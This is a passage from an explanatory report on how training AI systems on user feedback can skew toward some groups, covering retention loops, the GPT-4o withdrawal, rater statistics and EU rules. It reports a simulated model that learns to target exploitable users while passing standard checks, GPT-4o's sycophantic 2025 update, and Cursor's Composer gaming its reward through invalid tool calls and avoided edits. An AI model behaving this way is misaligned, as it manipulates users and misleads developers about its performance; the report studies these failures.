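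Targeting was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on public tests for flattery and toxicity. Reading a sample of conversations might also miss the problem, since a reviewer who read 50 at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with an exploitable user.

### How far the simulation applies to real users

The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce targeting, but it can't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers told the simulated users how to rate answers, and the booking tool always failed. In the risky-choices setting, users who took the risk always had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. Most conversations lasted one or two turns. The models were small by current standards, though harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma models with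 up to 27 billion parameters.

The team didn't run the experiment on real users, because repeatedly deploying and retraining the models would have been costly and potentially unethical. Commercial developers combine user feedback with other rewards, which might prevent some of this behaviour. But many chatbots now remember facts about their users, similar to the background notes in the experiment.

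Evidence from real conversations suggests that a minority of users is susceptible, but not that any company's model has learned to target them. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once. The most common severe form of disempowerment potential, a risk that the user would come to believe something false, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. Conversations with disempowerment potential received above-average approval. Rewarding that approval could teach a model to behave harmfully with certain people, but the study was observational and didn't test whether this had happened.

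The team also used artificial prompts to test a preference model, which is a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with greater disempowerment potential. Using a broader reward than users' clicks may therefore not be enough to protect vulnerable users.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, comparing very heavy users of the voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. They found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average over all users could hide what was happening to this group. The study didn't measure ratings, so it doesn't show whether these people also rated more responses. If they did, a reward model trained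 on ratings would give their reactions more weight.

### The withdrawal of GPT‑4o

Vocal users can also affect a product by persuading the company directly, as they did after OpenAI withdrew GPT‑4o on 7 August 2025. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company reversed its decision within days. OpenAI later said it had acted on clear feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who are paying subscribers. This statement doesn't show how much the public posts mattered compared with private complaints or cancelled subscriptions.

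Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. The posts were concentrated in much the same way as the ratings in the 990-and-10 example. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them, twice as many as the 208 accounts that posted only once. Lai warns that the people who posted may not represent all the users affected.

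A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), drew on more people but relied similarly on repeat posters. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each, so counting posts would overstate the number of accounts almost tenfold. Both numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT.

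OpenAI's figure for January 2026, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day, seems to confirm that few people cared. But several things kept that figure low:

- **Access:** According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't choose it.
- **Defaults:** Few people change a chatbot's settings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that before GPT‑5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. With GPT‑5, those shares rose to 7% and 24%.
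- **Routing:** As Wu describes, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to another model in sensitive or emotional conversations, whatever model the user had selected. People who valued GPT‑4o for such conversations had less reason to keep choosing it.

The protesters who posted under the hashtag were a small minority of ChatGPT's users. Even 0.1% of users could be several hundred thousand people, far more than ever posted under it. But the protesters may have spoken for many others who liked the model and said nothing.

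### The case for listening to the protesters

The number of people who complain is a poor measure of how much a change has hurt them. As in the Pell Grant example, a minority may have had far more at stake than everyone else. Lai found users who had spent a long time learning how the model behaved and building it into their work. One person who ran a creative business described the model's removal without notice as a huge blow.

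Some users said they relied on GPT-4o because of a disability, chronic illness or neurodivergence, and one called it "a vital accessibility aid", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. These statements don't show how many people relied on it this way, or whether another model would have served them as well. But a company can investigate a serious problem before knowing how common it is. Wu argues that companies should treat users' experiences as evidence about the effects of changing a model after release.

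About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two headings. These percentages are of posts, not people, so the most active accounts have more influence on them.

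There is also reason to be cautious about what the protesters wanted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that critics had accused a version of GPT‑4o of being agreeable to the point of flattery. People may become attached to a chatbot because it flatters them, and such attachment is weak evidence that the chatbot serves them well. But some people objected for other reasons, such as wanting time to move their work to another model.

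The effect of feedback also depends on what a company changes in response. Restoring GPT‑4o as an option took money and effort from OpenAI, but other users could ignore it. When OpenAI used the same feedback to shape GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, it affected everyone who used those models, including people who had preferred GPT‑5's cooler tone. OpenAI also added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which let people with different tastes adjust the same model.

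Protest didn't always succeed. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posting under the hashtag then reached its highest level in Wu's data, but OpenAI retired the model as planned. Business and education customers could still use it in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The campaign was still going that October, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). By then, one supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes similar complaints about the planned retirement of GPT‑5.6 in November, when some users called its replacement, GPT‑6.2, inferior. Each new model could really be worse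 for some people, or people could dislike losing any model they have grown used to. It would help to separate these explanations if the people who complain compared the two models without knowing which is which.

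## What happens when a system is repeatedly retrained on feedback?

When a developer releases a retrained system, users react to the new version, and their reactions become the data for the next round of training. A skew that starts small can grow in this feedback loop:

1. The system serves one group less well than another.
2. Some members of that group leave, or stay but stop rating.
3. The group's share of the next round's data falls.
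4. The developer fits a new version to that data, and it serves the group worse still.

Each version may fit the developer's data as well as possible. But that data represents the target population less and less well, even though the population hasn't changed.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this loop mathematically. It was motivated by products such as speech recognisers, which make more mistakes with minority accents and may drive those speakers away.

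### The retention model

In the model, a group's next size depends on its current size, how many members stay and how many people join:

next size = current size × share who stay + new arrivals

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. In the simplest version, a group with a 28% error rate loses 28% of its users. The developer then retrains the system to minimise the average error over everyone in the data, so a group's weight in training equals its share of users.

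Take an invented example in which 100 people join each group every round. When the groups are equal in size, the system gets 20% of each group's requests wrong. Each percentage point of share that a group gains lowers its error rate by 0.8 points, to a minimum of 5%, and each point it loses raises its error rate by 0.8 points. Group A starts with 600 users and group B with 400:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
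|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in group A | 600 | 628 | 662 | 703 |
| Users in group B | 400 | 388 | 374 | 357 |
| Group A's share | 60% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| Group A's error rate | 12% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Group B's error rate | 28% | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| Average error rate | 18.4% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 15.8% |

In round 1, group A loses 72 people and group B loses 112, and each gains 100. The developer retrains on the new mix, which makes group B do slightly worse in the next round.

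Group B's error rate rises by 5 points in three rounds, but the average over all users falls by 2.6 points, so a company that tracks only the average would see steady improvement. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) explains that this can happen in Hashimoto and colleagues' model because the badly served group counts for less in the average as it shrinks.

The model covers people who leave, but the same arithmetic applies to people who stay and stop rating. The company then couldn't detect the problem from its user numbers.

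### When the imbalance grows and when it settles

The gap between the groups in the example grows by 20% each round, from 200 people to 240, 288 and 346. The larger group gets better service, which widens the gap by 40%. But the larger group also has more people to lose, so the gap would shrink by 20% if both groups had the average 20% error rate.

If each extra point of share lowered a group's error rate by only 0.2 points, better service would add just 10% to the gap. Overall, the gap would still shrink by 10% each round, and group A's share would fall from 60% to 59%, 58% and 57%, moving back toward 50%. At 0.4 points, the gap would stay the same. The same initial skew can therefore correct itself or get worse, depending on how much improving accuracy for one group reduces it for the other. A large model that can serve both groups well should be less prone to this feedback loop than a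 small one that has to compromise between them.

Even a growing imbalance eventually settles in this example. Once group A reaches the minimum error rate of 5%, it levels off at about 2,000 users, because the 5% who leave then equal the 100 who join. Group B levels off at about 190 users, or 9% of the total. New arrivals keep group B from disappearing, but the system gets more than half of the group's requests wrong.

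Hashimoto and colleagues proved a more general condition for when an equal balance is unstable. Any small disturbance grows if a small change in the mix of data affects each group's error strongly enough, relative to how many people leave anyway and how sensitive they are to errors.

One of the paper's examples can illustrate a chatbot's tone. The system must choose a number, and one group wants −1 (blunt) while the other wants +1 (warm). If the developer minimises the average squared error, the best choice for equal groups is 0. With the paper's retention curve, the effect of a change in the mix is 4, above the threshold of about 3.4, so this compromise is unstable. If one group becomes larger, it pulls the tone towards its preference, the smaller group loses more people, and the tone moves further.

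The compromise is even more fragile if the developer minimises the average absolute error. The best choice is then the larger group's preference as soon as that group has a bare majority, and no retention curve can make the compromise stable. Preference collapse, in which a trained model almost always uses the majority's style, is similarly all-or-nothing. Developers whose training produces it may therefore be more exposed to the loop, although the proof doesn't cover chatbots.

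The loop can start without an initial skew. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 people, with 1,000 more joining each group every round. A simple classifier started out accurate for both. Chance differences gave one group slightly less data, and on most runs the classifier's accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In the run they illustrated, hardly any of the data came from that group by round 500.

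### A test with users

To see how real people would react, the team trained versions of a program that suggests the next word as someone types. The training data was 366,361 tweets, with the share in African-American English ranging from 10% to 90% and the rest in Standard American English. Then 1,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each copied out ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the program's help. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would continue to use such a system.

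Running the full loop live would have cost too much, so the team estimated retention from these answers and simulated the later rounds. For users assigned to African-American English, ordinary training gave a median satisfaction of 3.7 and a retention rate of 70%. Training that gave more weight to high-error examples raised these to 4.0 and 85%, with only a slight loss for the other group.

The experiment supports the link between how a developer trains a system and whether people say they would stay. It is weaker evidence that they would actually leave, because workers lost nothing by saying "no" at the end of a short paid task. The team also assigned workers to a dialect, so some probably copied tweets unlike anything they would write themselves.

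Satisfaction didn't depend only on accuracy either. Workers' comments suggested that they cared more about whether the program could complete slang than whether it could complete common words. A developer who estimated retention from the error rate alone would miss such differences.

### What later research adds

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) examines whether common fairness rules would stop the loop. One such rule requires the system to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. Under this rule and several others, the group with better initial retention can keep gaining share in every later round. The proof assumes that the system starts with very few users, split between the groups in the same proportions as new arrivals, and that as one group's share grows, its service improves and the other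 group's worsens.

A fairness rule helps only if it equalises whatever makes people stay. If loan applicants return when a lender approves them, equalising the accuracy of its decisions may not keep both groups coming back. A chatbot developer could equalise thumbs-up rates and still lose one group because of factual errors that its members notice only later. Zhang and colleagues show how to choose a suitable rule when the developer knows why people leave, but acknowledge that developers usually know this only in part.

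*Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats retaining every group of users as a control problem over time, in which each version of a model affects who stays to supply data for the next. Like the earlier work, it assumes that people are more likely to stay when the model performs well for them. These papers therefore extend the mathematics of the feedback loop without showing how strongly real users react to errors.

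Competition between services can change the outcome of retraining. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, people who leave do not move to another service. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) instead models people moving between several services, each of which retrains on its current users. The outcomes that last are those in which each group settles on one service, and they include the best outcome for users overall. Users generally do better with more services, because a group that one service neglects can become another's main source of data.

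They suggest this could happen with language models. If one model is better at creative writing and another at homework, each may attract more of the requests it already handles well. The large share of programming in Claude's conversations would fit this pattern, but it could also reflect how Anthropic designs and sells Claude.

Sorting doesn't guarantee good service for everyone. A small group may have no service that specialises in it. Switching is also harder than in the model if a user's files or colleagues are tied to one product. Sorting also makes each company's feedback less representative of the wider public, even as it becomes more representative of that company's users. Whether this counts as skew depends on the target population.

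Training data can also change without anyone leaving, because a model's answers may become training examples for the next model. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studied this in image classification, labelling people's roles in images, and text generation. Bias stayed more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. If 60% of the examples use style X, a model that samples from what it learned will use X about 60% of the time, so the next dataset will look much the same. A model that always picks the most likely style will use X every time, and the other styles will disappear from the data it supplies.

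This is relevant to products that train on their own best-rated answers. Meta's team rebuilds its rejection-sampling dataset with each new version of its character models, using recent conversations. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to one style, that style can become more common in each new dataset. The team's account doesn't show whether this happened. The team also used fresh judgements from annotators, which should make it less likely.

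### When dissatisfied users complain

People who are badly served sometimes stay and protest instead of leaving. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving a service, and "voice", staying and trying to change it. Earlier research that Lai reviews found collective protest more likely when a company imposes a change without consultation, offers few channels for complaint, and has become so central to people's lives that leaving is hard.

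Complaints can reverse the direction of the feedback loop. In the two-group example, suppose everyone whose request goes wrong complains before deciding whether to leave. Group B starts with 40% of the users but supplies 61% of the complaints (112 of 184). After three rounds, it has 34% of the users and supplies 71% of the complaints. A developer who works through the complaints will therefore pay more attention to group B as its service gets worse.

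This correction lasts only as long as dissatisfied people keep using the system. At Google, developers who wrote more negative messages were more likely to stop using the coding assistant.

Complaints can reveal faults that a company's own tests miss. In August 2025, Claude users began reporting worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not easily distinguish the early reports from normal variation in feedback. As the reports became more frequent and persistent in late August, it investigated and found three infrastructure bugs.

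Something similar happened in spring 2026, when several product changes made Claude seem forgetful or worse at coding. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its staff didn't at first reproduce the problems in their own use or in tests. It fixed one bug on 10 April and on 20 April withdrew an instruction meant to make answers shorter. Neither case involved retraining on feedback, but in both, users noticed a real problem that ordinary measurements hadn't clearly shown.

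A developer who follows complaints too closely can also overcorrect. Group B makes up 40% of users but files 61% of complaints, so weighting the groups by complaints could make the system worse for group A. Group A would then complain more, and the system could swing back and forth.

OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT‑4o in April 2025, but in August users complained that GPT‑5 was too cold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company responded by making GPT‑5 use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery, which suggests that the change didn't simply bring back the earlier problem.

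OpenAI kept adjusting its models' tone in 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It made GPT‑5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January and "more measured and grounded" on 10 February. On 3 March it released GPT‑5.3 Instant with fewer caveats and less overly declarative phrasing, and credited user feedback for the changes. On 16 March it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. These changes may be a series of overcorrections or steady improvements to different aspects of tone. The release notes don't identify which users asked for each change, so they aren't enough to tell the two apart.

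### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of training on user feedback took place over five days. OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

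OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also made it worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

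The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and released the model.

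The episode shows that good average ratings can hide a serious fault. Suppose approval starts at 80%, and an update raises it to 84% in 95% of conversations but lowers it to 40% in the rest. Average approval still rises to 81.8%. Ratings may not fall even in the conversations where the fault does harm, because users may click thumbs-up when the chatbot praises a plan they made in anger. Claude's users also gave above-average approval to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

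OpenAI didn't report that the people who clicked differed demographically from its other users, or that a few heavy users supplied much of the signal. Either could have been true, but the episode can be explained without them. OpenAI also didn't attribute the problem to the retention loop, which would require people to leave or stop rating over several rounds. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how sycophantic the thumbs-based reward alone would have made the model.

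User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem. The company spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including feedback, before deciding to act. Its account doesn't separate thumbs-down clicks from other feedback, so it is unclear whether the type of feedback used in training also helped reveal the problem.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later. But if a company measures long-term satisfaction only among current users, it will miss those who left, so the retention loop stays hidden.

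OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems of behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. In some cases, it planned an optional "alpha" phase for interested users to try a model before release. These testers may notice faults that staff miss, but they are self-selected, like people who click feedback buttons.

### Loops that run in hours

A company that releases a model every few months has time to notice that a group of users is leaving, but some companies now retrain their models much faster. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

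In a simplified version of Tab's reward given by Cursor's engineers, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when it estimates a lower chance. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

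That is a clear improvement for the average user, but it could create a feedback loop even if no users leave. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly in an uncommon programming language. It will learn to make few suggestions there, so the language's users will generate few acceptances or rejections, and the model will have little data from which to improve. The model still behaves somewhat randomly during training, which would provide some data. Cursor doesn't examine in its account whether this loop occurs.

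Jackson and colleagues published their account of Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, on 26 March 2026. Cursor retrains the model in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests for serious regressions before releasing it. In an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

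Cursor also found that missing feedback had misled Composer's training. The company had originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. A developer who discards conversations that end without a rating could create a similar incentive, since a model could improve its score by making dissatisfied users give up before they rate it.

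Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of answers with edits would have dropped sharply if the company hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work are less forgiving. This holds for faults users can see and report, but relying on real users offers less protection against the gradual loss of a small group, which can happen while the average reward is rising.

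At five hours per cycle, the 500 rounds in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation would take about 104 days. But in each of those rounds people decide whether to stay, and real users may not do that every time a model is retrained. Someone may put up with poor suggestions for weeks before cancelling a subscription, and more frequent retraining won't necessarily make them cancel sooner. Fast retraining could even help if the company notices the dissatisfaction and fixes the model before people leave.

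Meta's slower cycle shows how the choice of training data can strengthen or weaken the feedback loop. Seven of the eight versions of its character model that it released publicly increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These averages don't show whether any group used the characters less. When choosing training data, Nie and colleagues matched the mix of conversations either to current traffic or to quotas set in advance. If a region's users are leaving, matching current traffic will reduce their share of the training data, while a fixed quota will keep it constant. But a quota can't show what the users who left would have wanted, because it is filled with conversations from those who stayed.

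### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after a provider puts them on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also take appropriate measures to address any such loops.

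The rule covers only high-risk systems, not every chatbot that learns from thumbs ratings. A system is high-risk if it falls under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, or Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety laws. A recruitment tool that retrains on employers' choices could fall under the rule, while a general chatbot that retrains on users' clicks normally would not.

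Article 15 sets no numerical limit on bias and doesn't prescribe a method for detecting a loop. Its wording most directly covers systems whose outputs are fed back to them as training data. It could also be read to cover the retention loop, since biased outputs can change who supplies the next round's input.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rule's application to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

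High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. A system that retrains every few hours could lose this exemption if its small updates together count as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

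## How can demographic skew be measured?

A company can notice that a group is disappearing from its feedback only by comparing the people who rate with another set of people, called the benchmark. Choosing the benchmark is harder than making the comparison, which is simple arithmetic.

### Choosing a benchmark

Suppose a chatbot's users, and the adults of the country it operates in, divide by age like this:

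| | Under 35 | 35 to 54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| All adults | 30% | 30% | 40% |

If the developer has 1,000 raters under 35, 600 aged 35 to 54 and 400 aged 55 and over, the raters' age distribution matches the users' exactly. The oldest group has half as many raters as it would if the raters matched all adults, and the youngest has 1.67 times as many.

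*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) discusses which people should count, following a workshop on public feedback for AI at UC Berkeley in August 2026. One candidate is a product's users, and data about them is essential if AI affects society mainly through the people who use it. Dai studied ChatGPT users through posts on a Reddit forum, but calls those users "a very particular choice" of public. A workshop speaker showed poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Ratings that perfectly matched Claude's users could therefore still leave out much of what the public dislikes.

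Another candidate is the people who take part in studies and polls. Researchers can recruit them to match a census, but these people also choose whether to take part. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the workshop's participants were unsure how this affects who signs up.

Dai's remaining option is to accept reports from anyone who wants to submit one. This can reveal problems that no researcher thought to ask about. But nobody knows how many people had a problem and didn't report it, so nobody can calculate which groups are under-represented.

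The people a system affects may not use it. The legal scholar Michele Gilman, quoted on the page for Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023), defines public participation as giving influence to the people a system is most likely to affect. Recruiters use a recruitment tool, for example, but its results affect job applicants. The people giving ratings could match the population of recruiters in every respect and still include no applicants.

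The purpose of the feedback usually narrows the choice of benchmark. Current users are a sensible benchmark for finding out whether a new layout is annoying, but a poor one for deciding how a chatbot should discuss an election with a whole country. Where the purpose is unclear, a developer can calculate the skew against two or three benchmarks with little extra work and report all the results.

A benchmark also needs to be recent. ChatGPT's users were mostly men at first but not by mid-2025, so a group of raters that matched its early users would by then have been badly skewed toward men.

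### Testing the mix of raters

Now suppose the 2,000 raters are 1,200 people under 35, 560 aged 35 to 54, and 240 aged 55 and over, and the benchmark is current users. A chi-square goodness-of-fit test compares these counts with the ones the benchmark predicts:

| | Under 35 | 35 to 54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected raters | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Actual raters | 1,200 | 560 | 240 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
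| Difference squared ÷ expected | 40 | 2.7 | 64 |

Chi-square is the sum of the last row, 106.7. The test has two degrees of freedom because the total is fixed, so any two counts determine the third. If the raters were a random draw from the users, chi-square would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time and would practically never reach 106.7. The skew is not due to chance, and most of it comes from the oldest group, which has 60% as many raters as expected.

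Chi-square grows with the number of raters, so it can't show how large a skew is. The effect size w corrects for this:

w = √(chi-square / number of raters) = √(106.7 / 2,000) = 0.23

By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. The table compares this skew with a trivial one at different sample sizes:

| Raters | Split between the groups | Chi-square | w | Significant at 5%? |
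|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 / 28 / 12% | 2.7 | 0.23 | No |
| 2,000 | 60 / 28 / 12% | 106.7 | 0.23 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 50.2 / 29.9 / 19.9% | 0.03 | 0.004 | No |
| 2,000,000 | 50.2 / 29.9 / 19.9% | 33 | 0.004 | Yes |

A serious skew can fail to reach statistical significance in a sample of 50 raters. Among two million raters, a difference of a fifth of a percentage point is highly significant but makes no practical difference, so the developer of a popular chatbot will nearly always get a significant result and learn little from it.

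The effect size can also obscure the absence of a small group. If a group makes up 1% of users and none of its members rate anything, w is only about 0.1, which counts as small. The group's ratio of actual to expected raters is zero, which is much harder to overlook. Developers should therefore check this ratio for each group as well as w.

The chi-square test assumes that each count represents a different person. If everyone gave ten ratings and the developer counted ratings instead of people, the chi-square statistic would be ten times too large.

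### Intersections and small groups

Raters can match the benchmark on age and on gender and still be skewed on the combination. Suppose users divide equally between younger men, younger women, older men and older women, and 1,000 people rate:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Older | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Separate tests of age and gender would each give a chi-square of zero. But younger women and older men each have only 40% of their expected share, and a test of all four combinations would give a chi-square of 360.

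Combining three age groups, two genders, four regions and three levels of education makes 72 cells, so 2,000 raters would average about 28 per cell, and many cells would have far fewer. The chi-square test becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, so statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in most cells. When expected counts are lower, a developer can simulate thousands of random samples from the benchmark and see how often chance alone produces a mismatch as large as the real one.

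Small cells also produce alarming ratios by chance. A group with one rater where four were expected has a quarter of its expected share, but chance alone would produce one or none about 9% of the time. Merging every small group into "other" removes this noise but hides whether any one of those groups is missing. It is safer to choose a few important demographic combinations before looking at the data and to collect extra ratings from the people in them.

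### Does the skew change the result?

Skew does harm only where the groups disagree, so the next step is to compare their ratings. A developer can show recruited raters identical answers, or randomly assign each user one of two response styles. With random assignment, the groups may still ask different questions, so a group might favour a style because it suits those questions. Users also still choose whether to rate, so the ratings may not represent everyone in a group.

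Suppose two groups rate two styles, with 100 ratings in each cell:

| | Style X | Style Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, thumbs-up | 80% | 60% |
| Group B, thumbs-up | 50% | 60% |

A logistic regression can separate three things in this table:

log-odds of thumbs-up = a + b × (style Y) + c × (group B) + d × (style Y and group B)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient b compares style Y with style X in group A, and c compares group B's rating of X with group A's. The interaction, d, is how much the difference between the styles changes from group A to group B. The odds of a thumbs-up fall from 4 for X to 1.5 for Y in group A but rise from 1 to 1.5 in group B, so the interaction is a factor of 4 in the odds, or 1.39 on the log scale.

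If d were zero, group B might rate everything more harshly, but both groups would rank the styles in the same order. Skew would then change the overall approval rate but not which style has the higher average. In this example, X has the higher average when group B supplies less than two-thirds of the ratings, and Y does when group B supplies more.

Detecting interactions takes a lot of data. With 100 ratings per cell, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.5 to 2.2, but with 20 per cell it includes zero. In a balanced experiment, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many ratings as detecting an equally large average difference between styles. Failing to find a significant interaction in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is none. If people rate more than once, the model also has to account for their individual rating habits, as Maurer and colleagues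 did.

The same approach works for pairwise votes. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that if a reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting a Bradley–Terry model is the same as logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A developer can add a term that lets the weight on a feature, such as length or warmth, differ by group. The coefficient c drops out because a rater's general harshness affects both answers equally.

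Testing many combinations creates false alarms. Seven demographic characteristics and 20 topics give 140 possible interactions. If no real differences existed, a 5% threshold would still flag about seven of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.036%. At that threshold, even one false alarm is unlikely, but the test misses many real differences.

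The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The developer sorts the 140 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/140, the next with 0.05 × 2/140, and so on. The developer then finds the last p-value below its threshold and accepts that result and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The procedure suits a first search for problems, since the developer can check the accepted results with new data.

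A quicker check is to recalculate the result with each group weighted to its share of the benchmark. Suppose approval in the three age groups is 80%, 70% and 50%:

| Age mix | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Raters as collected (60 / 28 / 12%) | 73.6% |
| Current users (50 / 30 / 20%) | 71% |
| All adults (30 / 30 / 40%) | 65% |

The skew raises measured approval by 2.6 percentage points relative to current users and 8.6 points relative to all adults. A company that releases a model only when approval is above 70% would release this one if its target were current users, but not if it were all adults.

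If weighting changes the result, the developer knows that the skew matters. There could still be a large error even if the result stays the same, because weighting assumes that the older people who rated resemble the older people who didn't.

### Self-selection within groups

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error that self-selection causes. The expression applies to any average, even when the raters' demographics are unknown.

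Take a chatbot with a million users, half of whom are satisfied. Satisfied users are slightly more likely to rate it:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who rate | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Ratings | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |

Measured approval is 55%, which is 5 points too high. We can trace the error by assigning each user two numbers. R is 1 if the user rates and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The share of users who rate is f.

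The raters' average is the average of R × G over all users, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f), so:

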